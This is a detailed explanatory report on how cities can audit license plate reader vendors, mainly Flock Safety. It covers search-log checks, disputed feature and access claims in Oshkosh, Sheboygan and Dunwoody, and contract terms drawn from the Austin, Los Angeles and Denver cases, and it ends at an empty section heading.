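1. **Export the records.** The checker needs the full network audit log, the department's own search log, the list of agencies that currently have access, and the history of changes to sharing settings. A dashboard or public portal is no substitute, as Pflugerville learned.

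2. **Count searches by agency.** The number of different agencies matters more than the number of searches, since one busy department can produce thousands. An agency that appears for the first time, or whose searches suddenly jump, deserves a closer look.

3. **Compare the names with signed agreements.** Any agency in the log without an agreement is a finding, and so is any agency that has access without one, even if it has never searched. The settings history should show who let it in. If it doesn't, the city should ask the vendor in writing and keep the answer.

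4. **Sample the stated reasons.** A random sample of 400 searches gives a margin of error of five percentage points at most. That is enough to catch a widespread problem like Austin's, where more than 20% of searches in one quarter of 2025 had neither a case number nor a clear reason, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program*. For 30 or so of the sampled searches, the checker should also ask the searching agency for the matching case report.

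5. **Search the whole log for rare problems.** At San Francisco's rate, a sample of 400 would have only about a 2% chance of including even one improper search. The checker should therefore search every entry for words such as "ICE", "HSI" and "immigration", and separately review all searches by task forces and intelligence centers that work with federal agencies.

6. **Test the settings from outside.** The city can ask a department that should have no access to search for a city-owned car that has just driven past several cameras. If the search returns any of the city's reads, the settings have failed. If it does so and the log has no entry for it, the log has failed too.

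7. **Repeat the check every month, and after any major software update.** Mountain View's statewide lookup stayed open for more than a year. If its log was complete, the first monthly comparison with the list of approved agencies would have exposed the problem.

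## Checking claims about features, vendor access and security

A search log shows who looked at a city's data, but not everything the software can do with it. Claims about features are among the easiest to test because the police already have access to the product. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, officers disproved one such claim in a morning, but the council had already voted the night before.

### The heat map in Oshkosh

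On April 21, 2026, the Oshkosh Common Council considered renewing its agreement for 25 Flock cameras. Three weeks earlier, after about three hours of discussion, it had voted 4-3 to postpone the decision. Council member Brad Spanbauer asked Flock's representative whether the system made "a heat map of a vehicle's movement" from the stored images of a car that someone had searched for. The representative replied, "No, that is not available," according to WTAQ (2026). The council cut the contract from two years to one and approved it 5-2.

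The next morning, police staff told Chief Dean Smith that the system did make such maps. He checked on the screen himself and withdrew his support for the contract. At a special meeting that evening, the council voted 7-0 to rescind its approval. WFRV reports that Smith would not speculate on whether the representative had lied or made a mistake.

Flock said activists had "misinterpreted and weaponized" its statements. Its communications chief, Josh Thomas, told WFRV that the representative had thought the question was about whether the system can track people, which he said it cannot. But Thomas confirmed to NBC 26 that a mapping tool shows when a plate passed particular cameras during the 30 days that Flock keeps plate reads.

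Spanbauer had asked about a vehicle, so the answer was wrong, though a speaker can easily mishear a question in a long meeting. Flock called the error a "minor nuance", but a map makes a driver's routine obvious at a glance. Flock has a point that the map adds no new data, since an officer could plot the same reads by hand. Still, one member who had voted yes said that many of them had thought the system was more limited.

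City employees knew about the map and could have answered the council's question without Flock. Oshkosh police had used the cameras since 2023. Before a meeting, a council can send the vendor written questions and ask it to state in writing whether each function is on, exists but is off, or does not exist. "Not available" could mean either of the last two. An officer who uses the system every day can then log in to the city's account, look up a city-owned car and open every option on the results page while council members watch.

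A demonstration can prove that a system has a function, but not that it lacks one, because the vendor may hide the function from that user's account or sell it as an extra. The city also needs the vendor's written answer. WTAQ reports that Oshkosh has since set up a commission of police officials, IT staff, residents and a cybersecurity expert to recommend what the department should look for in other vendors.

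### Traffic data in Sheboygan

A demonstration would probably not have shown Sheboygan, Wisconsin, the disputed feature, because it was not part of the software the city's police used. In March 2026, a Flock salesperson emailed the city's public works staff offering to sell them five years of traffic and speed data. The cameras were already collecting it, so the city would need no new hardware or software, according to FOX6 News' *Flock out, Axon in*. Mayor Ryan Sorenson said Flock had never told the city about this.

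CBS 58's *Sheboygan police chief, city administrator recommend ending Flock Safety contract* reports that Sheboygan police say they learned only in July of actions by Flock that violated the contract. The police did not specify the actions, but if they meant the data offer, they learned of it about four months after the email was sent. The city put bags over its 15 cameras in August. On September 8, the council voted unanimously not to renew the contract, according to NBC 26's *Sheboygan Common Council Unanimously votes to end Flock Camera Contract*.

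Flock replied that it uses only aggregate statistics, which it separates from the records of individual vehicles and keeps for five years. In FOX6 News' *Flock Safety responds as Wisconsin agencies drop camera contracts* (2026), the company added that it does not sell the data and that its Traffic Analytics product contains no plate data. If this is right, the risk to any one driver is small, because the average speed on a road does not identify individual drivers.

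The stronger complaint is that Flock did not disclose the collection. Flock Safety's *Shape a safer future, together* (2026), a set of slides for Whitewater, another Wisconsin city, lists "No speed tracking" under the heading "Ethically built". A council member who read that slide would hardly expect the cameras to measure speed at all, although Flock could argue that it does not track the speed of any particular car.

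Sheboygan's own paperwork contained only a partial warning. The agreement in the City of Sheboygan's *Licensing, Hearings, and Public Safety Committee Agenda* (2023) gave Flock a permanent right to use anonymized data, so a careful reader could have expected some information to outlast the 30-day limit on footage. But speeds and traffic counts were not on the list of features. Under the agreement, Flock also "shall not sell Anonymized Data". Flock may have a defense if it sells a service built on that data and not the data itself, though the city could reasonably call that a sale.

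The offer of five years of data is also odd. The city was arranging to install the 15 cameras in December 2023, so the cameras could have collected little more than two years of data by March 2026. Perhaps the salesperson meant how long Flock keeps the data. The city could have found out by asking for a sample with dates and camera locations.

The police chief in nearby Kenosha said that he and other chiefs had not known about the traffic data either, and that it was part of the reason his city was leaving Flock. Kenosha is replacing its 31 Flock cameras with 31 from Axon, which combine plate reading with live video. FOX6 found that eight months after Kenosha signed the Axon contract, nobody in its government had mentioned the new cameras at a public meeting.

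### Flock employees in Dunwoody's cameras

Records from Dunwoody, Georgia, a suburb of Atlanta, contradict Flock's claim that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", which appeared on the company's website, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. Resident Jason Hunyar requested the event log of the city's Flock account, which also included video that the Marcus Jewish Community Center shares with police. On July 23, 2025, a Flock business development manager opened feeds from the center's gym and pool. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026) reports that a vice president for business development opened a feed from the center's gymnastics room on September 30.

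The log records when someone opens a video stream but not when they close it, so a 30-second demonstration and an afternoon of watching would leave the same entry. Hunyar (2026) acknowledges this in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, but his title goes further than the evidence. He also counts 185 times since the start of 2025 that the vice president viewed live or recorded footage. Van Pelt, in *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, on the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, says all 185 involved the community center's cameras, but Hunyar does not say this.

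Flock's explanation is that Dunwoody belonged to its "demo partner program", in which cities allow selected employees to demonstrate new products. According to the company's *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), engineers can also enter a customer's account to fix faults if they have explicit permission. Mayor Lynn Deutsch said she was "concerned and perplexed" by the viewing, but that the city's earlier agreement had allowed Flock to use the city's cameras for demonstrations, as reported in Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026).

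The employees therefore probably had the city's permission, although van Pelt writes that Dunwoody never produced the demo agreement in response to Hunyar's requests. The city's permission would not make the website's statement true, and the gymnastics camera belonged to the community center, not the city. Flock later apologized to the center.

The employees' accounts matter beyond Dunwoody because other departments' logs attributed their searches to Dunwoody police. A city that compared its log with its list of approved agencies would have found Dunwoody on the list and had no reason to suspect that Flock employees ran the searches. According to van Pelt, in *The Platform*, a list of users from February 2026 shows six Flock employees with owner-level access, equivalent to that of a department administrator. The vice president ran more than 400 searches in 2025, for terms such as "unicycle"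 and "rocket car", which look like product demonstrations.

Such searches have also become harder to trace because Flock's network audit log no longer includes plates or officers' names. The company told FOX6 that people had used released logs to identify undercover officers, and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained. That is a good reason to redact the logs released to the public, but a weaker reason to withhold officers' names from the city whose data they searched.

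Van Pelt reports that Dunwoody's IT staff had reviewed the logs in March and found no issues. A reviewer looking for intruders could easily overlook accounts that the city had authorized. In April, the council unanimously approved a new agreement without the demonstration provision. Flock says that in other cities it will train employees to hold demonstrations in more public places, such as retail parking lots, so those cities should ask whether they belong to the demonstration program.

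Vendors can also control the cameras themselves. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) reports that Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after police there had ordered it shut down, and that a resident, not the company, told the department. The board was arguing for limits on Flock and does not explain why the company reactivated the camera, which could have been a mistake. A city that ends or pauses service should keep one login until the vendor removes the last camera, and use it to confirm that new reads have stopped. It can also cover the cameras, as Sheboygan did, which works regardless of the vendor's settings.

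### What "CJIS compliant" and SOC 2 mean

Vendors often answer questions about security with a list of labels. Each label usually has a narrower meaning than a council would assume.

| Label | Who checks it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CJIS compliant" | The vendor makes the claim; state and FBI auditors review police agencies' compliance | Rules for protecting information from the FBI's criminal justice systems | Data outside those rules, and any official certificate for the product, since the FBI issues none |
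| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | Whether the vendor's own security controls worked over a period of months | Any subject or system the vendor left out of the review |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification company that the vendor hires | Whether the vendor has an organized way to manage security risks | Whether a particular camera or program is secure |

The CJIS rules matter most for hot lists, which contain records from the FBI's database of stolen cars and wanted people. The rules may not cover a license plate read of an unlisted car or video of a swimming pool. Van Pelt argues that the Dunwoody access conflicted with a CJIS rule that limits each user's access to what their job requires. The argument is persuasive for any sales account that could open hot list records, but less so for the community center's video, which residents minded most.

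According to van Pelt, the current CJIS policy is about 600 pages long, and agencies have until October 2027 to meet all of it. A city should therefore ask a vendor which version it claims to meet and which requirements it leaves to the city.

A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and whether the system processes data correctly. Flock's covers security and availability, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform*. The report is useful evidence that the company follows its own security procedures, but it doesn't assess whether Flock uses personal data only as promised or whether its cameras read plates correctly. A city should read the full report instead of relying on a SOC 2 logo in a vendor's presentation, because the report also normally lists the precautions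 that customers must take themselves.

In its slides for Whitewater, Flock claims that it stores all data with "end-to-end encryption including" CJIS, SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several other labels, none of which is a kind of encryption. One, HECVAT, is a questionnaire that vendors fill in for universities. End-to-end encryption usually means that the company carrying the data cannot read it, but Flock has said that its engineers can enter customers' accounts. A city should ask who holds the encryption keys.

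Whitewater officials received questions about security and other concerns. In a memo included in the City of Whitewater's *Flock Safety Information* (2026), the police department answered with its own policy, Flock's response and supporting documents, and recommended no change. Flock's answers may have been correct, but the memo does not mention any check by anyone outside the company or the police department.

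### Stolen passwords

The labels also did not guarantee that logins required multi-factor authentication, a basic protection in which users provide a second proof of identity, such as a code or a security key, in addition to a password. In a November 2025 letter (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for offering this protection but not requiring it. Flock had confirmed to Congress in October that it was optional.

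Congressional staff searched a public tool that tracks passwords stolen by malware and found at least 35 Flock customer accounts listed. This does not show that anyone used the passwords to search plate data. The number of stolen passwords could be higher, since the staff used only one tool.

The letter also describes a police detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, whose login a federal drug agent used for several searches. The detective said members of his task force commonly used it. His department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a reporter uncovered the sharing. The extra step would have made sharing harder, though a willing officer can still approve a colleague's login.

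Flock did offer the protection, and departments like Palos Heights had left it off. But Flock had told Congress that about 75% of its police customers had joined national lookup, so one department's stolen password could expose data from thousands of others. A city that shares its reads cannot protect them by securing only its own accounts, which is a strong argument for making the protection mandatory for everyone.

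Three months after the letter, a Flock public relations manager told Dunwoody's council that "our customers' data has never been hacked", according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026). He acknowledged that people had found weaknesses in the company's devices. Benn Jordan, who makes videos about technology, had shown that he could watch live video from a Flock camera on a trail about 10 miles from Dunwoody's city hall. Flock blamed the cell carrier. The manager's statement could be true if "hacked" means only a break-in to Flock's own servers. A council will learn more by asking whether any outsider has ever viewed a customer's video, used a customer's account or taken control of a camera, whoever was at fault.

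### What a city IT office can check

The IT office can start with an inventory of every feature, including those that are switched off. It should record what data each feature collects, how long the vendor keeps that data, who can use the feature and when the council approved it. Staff should fill in the inventory from the city's own account, then ask the vendor to add anything missing and sign it. The inventory should have a separate entry for data that the vendor collects for its own use, because Sheboygan's police could not have seen the traffic statistics on their screens.

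The office should require multi-factor authentication for every user, preferably with a security key or another method that a fake login page cannot defeat. If the vendor's software can use the city's login system, employees who leave will lose access to the software when the city closes their accounts. Every month, the office should compare the list of users with the payroll and require a written explanation for the access of anyone not on it, including the vendor's staff. Hunyar reports that Flock employees had disabled multi-factor authentication for some Dunwoody users, so the monthly review should also check that it is on for every user.

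The vendor should provide a log of everything its employees do in the city's account, with their names, the reason for each visit, and the times they opened and closed any video. The city can test this log by asking the vendor's support staff to fix a small problem that requires them to enter the account, then checking whether the visit appears in the log.

In an independent security test, hired specialists try to break into a system. Flock Safety has hired Bishop Fox to test all of its hardware and software. Flock writes that it expects the testers to find weaknesses and that silence would be "concerning". That is sensible, but the testers work for Flock, so the city should ask to read their report under a confidentiality agreement. It needs to know which products they tested, what serious problems they found, and whether they confirmed the repairs.

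Jordan told Axios that cities should get an independent audit before they hire a surveillance vendor. A city that hires its own testers will need the vendor's written permission. Sheboygan's agreement, for example, prohibited the city from tampering with the cameras or reverse engineering the software. Several cities with the same product could share the cost of testing it.

Finally, the office needs notice of every new feature before the vendor turns it on, and the contract can require that notice. One named employee should receive these notices, update the inventory and repeat the demonstration after each major software release. Every other department should forward the vendor's sales emails to that person.

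## Turning claims into contract terms

A city that has tested a vendor's claim still needs a way to hold the vendor to it. A representative's answer at a council meeting usually does not bind the vendor, because the standard contract excludes anything the two sides did not write down. Several cities have negotiated better terms, but some of those terms help only if the city can find out when the vendor breaks them.

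### Why a sales statement may bind no one

Everett, Washington, signed a $225,000 contract with Flock that includes an entire-agreement clause (City of Everett, 2024). The clause makes the written contract the "complete and exclusive statement" of the agreement and cancels all earlier discussions, spoken or written. If a Flock representative had told Everett's council that the cameras read 99% of plates correctly, but the contract did not include that figure, the city would probably have had no contractual right to that level of accuracy. Everett also agreed that its purchase did not depend on anything Flock had said about future features.

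Such clauses have a fair purpose, since they spare both sides an argument over who said what in a meeting. They don't usually protect a company that lied, but deliberate fraud is hard to prove.

Other clauses can weaken a claim even if it is in the contract. Flock promised the City of Everett only "reasonable efforts" to minimize errors, provided the service "as is" and gave no warranty about results. If a camera is defective, the city's sole remedy is for Flock to try to repair or replace it. Neither side is liable for inaccurate data, and neither can owe the other more than the previous twelve months' fees. If a misread plate led to a wrongful stop and the driver won a large settlement from Everett, the city would have trouble recovering any of it from Flock. State law may override some of these limits, so the city attorney should check before anyone signs.

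A city can also make the vendor's claims part of the contract. Fort Bend County, Texas (2024), wrote its own cover agreement and attached Flock's price quote and sole-source letter as exhibits. A sole-source letter explains why no competitor offers the same thing, so it tends to contain many product claims. Attaching it lets the county argue that those claims are promises. A city could also attach the sales slides and the vendor's written answers to the council's questions. It should specify that its cover agreement prevails if the documents conflict, since a contract can instead give priority to the vendor's terms, as Everett's does with Flock's.

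### Terms that change on a website

Some cities sign a short order form and accept the remaining terms by reference. The order form for Monroe, Washington, has the city confirm that it has read and agreed to the terms on Flock's website. A city that signs such a form should save a dated copy of the web terms, because the vendor can change them.

Stanley counted at least four changes to Flock's terms and conditions in the seven months to February 16, 2026. One removed the sentence "Flock does not own and shall not sell Customer Data". Another added a perpetual right to use customers' data to improve Flock's services. Flock Safety replied in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that the deleted sentence was redundant because the company cannot and does not sell the data. It called the perpetual license standard in the software industry, since improvements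 to a shared product outlast any one customer's contract.

That may well be Flock's practice. But a company can change its practice without asking its customers, so a written promise not to sell their data was useful to them.

Flock restored the promise in August 2026. Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, explains the new terms in *Building on Trust*. Sharing data without the customer's authorization now counts as a prima facie breach, meaning Flock is presumed to be in breach unless it can show otherwise. Flock also gave up its right to disclose confidential customer data to a government agency because of a risk of imminent harm.

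These changes favor customers, but they apply only to those whose contracts refer to the online terms. A city with a fixed agreement keeps its old wording. Under the new terms, questionnaires also do not alter the agreement, so Flock's answers on a city's security form may be no more binding than a remark to the council. A fixed contract is still safer, because the city can ask for an amendment when the vendor's standard terms improve and ignore changes that make them worse.

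### What to put in writing

| Term | What the city should be able to enforce | Wording to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A performance figure, a test and a consequence for failing it | "As is" |
| Ownership and license | City ownership of all data, and a license that ends with the contract | A narrow definition of "customer data" |
| Retention | A deletion deadline that includes backups and anonymized data | A license that outlasts the deadline |
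| Sharing | A list of agencies with access, which only a named city official can change | Permission to disclose data "for investigative purposes" |
| Audit | Full logs, the history of settings and the vendor's own access records | Summaries that the vendor prepares |
| Breach notice | Notice within a fixed time of any unauthorized access, including by the vendor's staff | A duty that covers only hacking |
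| Damages | A fixed sum per violation, outside the general liability cap | A cap on all claims at one year's fees |
| New features | Each one stays off until the city agrees in writing | Terms that cover all future products |
| Exit | Dates for removing cameras and deleting data, with written proof | No right to leave early |

Vendors advertise data ownership more than any other term, but its meaning depends on how the contract defines customer data. In Flock's drone contract with the City of Everett, "Customer Data" excludes data to the extent that Flock's services or hardware have processed it, as well as anything Flock's radar collects. Under a contract like this, Flock could truthfully tell a council that customers own their data while keeping much of what the program produces.

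### Austin's audit

Austin's council set rules before police began a trial of license plate readers in March 2024. Police had to delete the data after seven days unless an investigation needed it. They could not use it to investigate protected speech, reproductive care or immigration status, and could share it only under narrow conditions. The council also required an audit. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) covers the trial from March to December 2024.

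| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plates scanned | About 75 million | Police estimate; auditors verified about 11 million, all from Axon cameras |
| Hot list matches | 13,122 | Flock cameras only |
| Arrests | 165 | Police figures |
| Prosecutions | About 133 | Replies from prosecutors, some of them incomplete |
| Missing or endangered people found | 1 | Police figures |
| Incorrect or unjustified stops | 0 | 286 forms that officers filled in about stops |

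The auditors could not verify Flock's scans because police had not saved the records before the system deleted them. Police blamed Flock, saying it had told them it would keep the scan metadata for 30 days. They found only seven days' worth. The auditors instead attributed the gaps to a misunderstanding of the deletion period and to missed deadlines. Either way, a clause requiring the vendor to deliver the counts every week would have prevented the problem. Police later began to receive complete weekly data from both vendors.

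The auditors counted an alert as wrong only if police acted on it, so the zero in the last row leaves out any misread that an officer noticed and ignored. The number of scans is also inflated, because an Axon camera in a patrol car can record the same plate several times while following one vehicle.

The auditors thought the police had mostly followed the council's rules. They were more worried about the contract, which gave Flock a "non-exclusive, worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free right and license" to use aggregated data to develop its products and for "crime prevention efforts". The contract required Flock to remove personally identifying information first but did not define that term. The auditors reasoned that Flock might keep parts of the scans for longer than seven days, and that another agency could then obtain them for an investigation the council had ruled out.

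The same clause let Flock disclose the original data, including footage, for other law enforcement agencies to search. This seems even harder to reconcile with the council's resolution. Austin police required a form and a nondisclosure agreement before they shared anything, and the audit records only three requests. The audit contains no evidence that Flock disclosed data under this clause, and the short retention period would have limited the damage.

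Austin could probably have gotten better wording. Stanley (2025), in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*, reports that the ACLU of Massachusetts found a similar license in Flock's default agreement, and that Boston police had negotiated changes to it. Austin's lawyers told a council committee that they had raised concerns while reviewing the contract, according to the Austin Monitor. Vanessa Fuentes, then mayor pro tem, said the audit left her without trust in the city's legal department. If the lawyers did warn someone, it would be more useful to find out who decided to sign anyway.

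The council was due to vote on June 5, 2025, on continuing the program indefinitely. Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025) reports that dozens of opponents came to City Hall for a discussion on June 3, and that City Manager T.C. Broadnax then withdrew the item. The program ended on June 30, so the council never voted on whether to keep the cameras under a narrower license.

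### Los Angeles and its three vendors

In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that Los Angeles police had bought license plate readers from three companies on very different terms.

Motorola's five-year contract, signed in 2022, had the strictest limits on data sharing. The company may not give plate data to anyone outside the department without written direction from the head of the department's IT bureau, and it may not give any to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at all. The absolute ban covers only ICE, so the bureau head could authorize sharing with Customs and Border Protection, which gained access to Flock cameras elsewhere in 2025. The department can audit Motorola's privacy and security program once a year with 30 days' notice, but the inspector general's review doesn't mention the department ever doing so.

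The Axon contract makes the department the sole owner of its data and covers security and deletion, but it has no specific terms on how long Axon keeps plate data or how police can search it. The department also had no written agreement with either company to protect the Axon data that police searched through Flock's software, and the inspector general could not determine how much of that data Flock could access. The lack of an agreement was serious because the department had more than ten times as many Axon cameras as Flock cameras.

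Flock's own agreement, from June 2023, let the company use the data it collected for any purpose. A second agreement, for the 50 cameras on loan after the Palisades Fire, gave the police ownership of the data but let Flock anonymize it and use it to develop products. It had no provisions for data breaches caused by Flock. The second agreement was for six months from January 2025, but the cameras were still on loan in July 2026.

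The Motorola contract contains the kind of data safeguards that the state auditor recommended in 2020, which suggests that the department knew how to get them in a normal purchase. It didn't take the same care with the free loan or the link between Axon and Flock. The inspector general therefore recommended that the Police Commission approve a formal agreement with every plate reader vendor, even if no money changes hands.

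The department let its main Flock agreement lapse that month. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026) gives July 11 as the expiration date, but the inspector general dates it to June. If the inspector general is right, police used the cameras for about a month with no agreement in force. On July 14, the commission voted to suspend Flock deployments pending more oversight and public input, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

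*LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, in talks on a new contract, the department wanted to own all data and metadata and to bar Flock from sharing it or using it to train AI. The department was in a strong position to ask for these terms because it had already stopped using Flock's cameras and could still use those from two other vendors. Flock said the contract's lapse was a surprise, attributed it to "misconceptions" and hoped to resume the partnership. By late September, officials had approved a plate reader pilot, and an Axon technology deal was heading to the city council, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026).

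### Denver's $100,000 penalty

Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension for the city's 111 Flock cameras in May 2025. Mayor Mike Johnston still extended the contract twice without a council vote, which he could do because the extensions cost less than $500,000 (Axios, *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal*, 2025).

On October 22, Johnston announced the second extension, for five months at no added cost. Outside agencies would lose access to the data unless they agreed in writing not to share it with the federal government. Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared the data with federal authorities, according to Denver7's *Denver bans sharing of license plate reader data with the feds*.

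These safeguards were not yet in a signed contract in January 2026, though the mayor's office said Flock had agreed to them verbally, according to Denverite reporting relayed in Hoodline's *Denver's license plate spy cameras keep rolling without a signed deal* (2026). If Denver's existing contract had an entire-agreement clause like Everett's, the city might not have been able to collect the penalty during those months.

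Nine council members had asked City Auditor Tim O'Brien not to sign the extension, and in February he refused to countersign it. He said that 80% of those with access to the data were outside the Department of Public Safety, and that the department did not know what happened to the data after other agencies received it. According to CBS News' *Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*, the mayor's office replied that the contract had taken effect when Johnston signed it, and that the auditor's role was to check approvals, paperwork and funding, not to give legal analysis. The mayor's office may be right about the city charter, but its reply doesn't address O'Brien's concern about the data. His 80% figure is hard to interpret because it may include agencies that had lost access in October.

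Days later, Johnston announced that Denver would replace Flock with Axon under a one-year, $150,000 contract. His office said the contract would go to the council, although the price was far below $500,000. *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock*, in Colorado Politics, reports the terms city officials planned. Denver would own all the data, Axon would delete it after 21 days unless an investigation needed it, and the city would opt out of all sharing. Johnston also promised that nobody would use the data to train AI. These terms address most of the complaints about Flock, but the city still has to check that Axon follows them.

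### When the city has to find the breach

A penalty deters a vendor only if the vendor expects the city to detect a violation. If a city detects one violation in ten, a $100,000 penalty costs the vendor an average of $10,000 per violation. Denver also had to establish that Flock was responsible for the sharing, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

Under that condition, the penalty might not have covered a federal agent's 26 searches of Denver's data through a Loveland police account, because Flock could have argued that Loveland shared the data by lending out the login. The penalty fits Flock's 2025 pilot program better, since Flock itself gave federal agencies their accounts.

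In Dayton, Ohio, the city was at fault because a police commander turned on automatic sharing without setting up the approvals that the city's rules required. Outside agencies then ran about 7,100 immigration-related searches that could have included Dayton's cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. Dayton could not determine how many of those searches returned its data, so it would have struggled to count the violations even if Flock had caused the sharing.

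The contract therefore has to say what counts as one violation. The 26 searches from Loveland could count as one violation, worth $100,000, or as 26, worth $2.6 million. The city should also exempt the penalty from the general liability cap. If Everett's $225,000 was a year's fees, a cap at that amount would cover only two $100,000 penalties. American courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is a punishment rather than an estimate of the harm, so the city should record how it chose the figure. The figure could include the cost of investigating a breach, notifying residents and replacing the system.

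A city can make violations easier to detect by requiring the vendor to report on itself. For example, the vendor could have to deliver complete logs every month, give notice of any unauthorized access within 72 hours of discovering it, and have an executive certify each quarter which agencies had access. The vendor would owe a separate, smaller payment for a missing log or late notice. A missing log is much easier to prove than secret data sharing. If a certification proved false, the city would also have a dated, signed misrepresentation.

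A penalty with these additions is worth having, though it would not stop a vendor's software from exposing data by accident. The monthly log check would still be the city's main protection.

### Getting out

A right to end a contract doesn't guarantee that the cameras will come down. Evanston, Illinois, switched off its 19 Flock cameras on August 26, 2025, and gave 30 days' notice. Biometric Update reports that Flock took some cameras down and then reinstalled them without the city's permission. Flock said the reinstalled cameras were inactive, but the last two stayed up until March 2026. Officials in Verona, Wisconsin, repeatedly asked Flock to remove their cameras after the contract ended, and finally covered them. 404 Media's *Flock objects to our removing their equipment* describes a Flock work order that scheduled those cameras for maintenance instead of removal.

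An exit clause should set a removal date, after which the city may take the cameras down itself and bill the vendor. It should also require written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the data, including backups and any copies that its subcontractors hold.

The timing of an exit right matters too. The City of Boulder negotiated an opt-out when its Flock contract came up for renewal, while it was preparing to invite competing bids. The City of Everett can leave its drone radar contract without penalty during the first 365 days, but after that it generally has to pay for the rest of the term. It pays $50,000 at signing and $450,000 a year after the first year, so it should finish any testing before the larger payments begin.

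A city may also want to end its contract if another company buys the vendor. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board warned that Flock's proposed contract would let Flock transfer the agreement to a buyer without the city's consent, and Everett's contract has the same provision. A city could require notice of a sale and the right to end the contract and have its data deleted before the new owner takes over.

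### One claim rewritten as a clause

A presentation by FCPS, the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, gives Flock's plate readers a 93% accuracy rate. The figure alone creates no obligation and doesn't define an error. A city could turn it into a clause like this:

> The Vendor warrants that the system correctly reads 93% of the plates that pass its cameras. Every three months, the City will record its own video at cameras and times of its choice, including at night. It will randomly select 600 different vehicles whose plates two reviewers can read in the video. A reading is correct if the system stored the full plate number and the right state. A missed plate is an error. The system passes if at least 546 of the 600 readings are correct. If the system fails, the Vendor has 30 days to fix it at its own expense, and the City will then repeat the test. If it fails again, the City owes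 no fees from the date of the first failed test until the system passes. The City may also end the contract without penalty and recover any prepaid fees for the remaining term. These remedies apply despite any disclaimer or limit on liability elsewhere in this agreement.

The pass mark of 546 is 91% of the sample. A system that really reads 93% of plates would pass about 97 times in 100, while one that reads 88% would pass about once in 100. The city doesn't have to prove that a misread harmed anyone, because the fees stop automatically after the second failure. Without the last sentence of the clause, the vendor could argue that its "as is" disclaimer cancels the warranty.

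A vendor may object that it can't guarantee accuracy from a badly placed camera. That is reasonable, since Flock blamed Roseville's many misreads partly on the deployment the city had requested. The contract can require the vendor to approve each location in writing before installation, or to list any locations it wants excluded from the warranty. The city would then know, before paying, which cameras the vendor doesn't expect to reach 93%.

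## Who discovers false claims, and what follows

A buyer can't enforce a penalty for a false claim until somebody discovers that the claim is false. In the best-documented cases, police or other city staff, a resident, a reporter, or a state or federal official made the discovery, often years after the purchase. Neither the purchasing office nor the council discovered any of these false claims. Most buyers could then leave the contract but got no compensation.

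### Ten cases compared

| Buyer | What the buyer believed | Who found otherwise | How | How long after purchase or first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oshkosh, Wisconsin | The system doesn't map a car's movements | Police staff | Knew or opened the software | Over three years, but a day after the claim |
| Mountain View, California | Only approved agencies can search | Police | Internal audit | About a year and a half |
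| Sheboygan, Wisconsin | The cameras record only plates and vehicle features | City staff | Sales email from Flock | Over two years |
| Pflugerville, Texas | Nationwide sharing is off | A resident | Public records request | At least six months |
| Dunwoody, Georgia | No Flock employee views the footage | A resident | Public records request | Six years or more |
| Palo Alto, California | Agencies outside California don't search the data | Reporters | Newspaper investigation | Six years or more |
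| Loveland, Colorado | Immigration agencies have no direct access | Reporters | Police records | Unclear |
| Illinois cities | Immigration agencies have no direct access | Secretary of state | Audit of 12 police agencies | Varies |
| Utah attorney general | Banjo's software uses artificial intelligence | State auditor | Product review | About two years |
| School districts | Evolv's scanners detect all weapons | Federal Trade Commission | Investigation | 17 to 32 months |

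Some of these cases are weaker than others. The Sheboygan case concerns something Flock left out, and Evolv settled without admitting anything. The long gaps in some rows start at the city's first use of the cameras, not at the false statement. Oshkosh approved its cameras in 2022, according to NBC 26's *Oshkosh ends Flock Safety contract but will keep license plate readers*, and Dunwoody has used Flock since 2019, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*.

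The Mountain View Voice reports that Palo Alto police learned of the outside searches only in December 2025, more than a year after Flock had switched off the feature that allowed them. The police chief says the city appeared in nationwide searches but nobody actually shared its data, because officers elsewhere could search only the whole system at once, and only for a complete plate number. This is not very reassuring, because if the car had passed a camera in Palo Alto, the officer would presumably have seen where.

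Four of the buyers could have learned the truth before they paid. A demonstration would have settled the Oshkosh claim, a written question about everything the cameras record might have settled Sheboygan's, and Utah and the schools could have run trials. The other six cases concern access to data, and search logs have no entries until people start using the system. Even a careful review before the purchase would probably have missed those problems, so a city also has to schedule checks afterward.

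Such checks can work quickly. Berkeley police found in their own audit in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", according to Berkeley PAB. Flock could have checked its inaccurate claims about federal access the same way before making them. In his August 2025 statement correcting those claims, Langley wrote that Flock had worked out what happened from the audit logs its customers use.

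### What the known cases leave out

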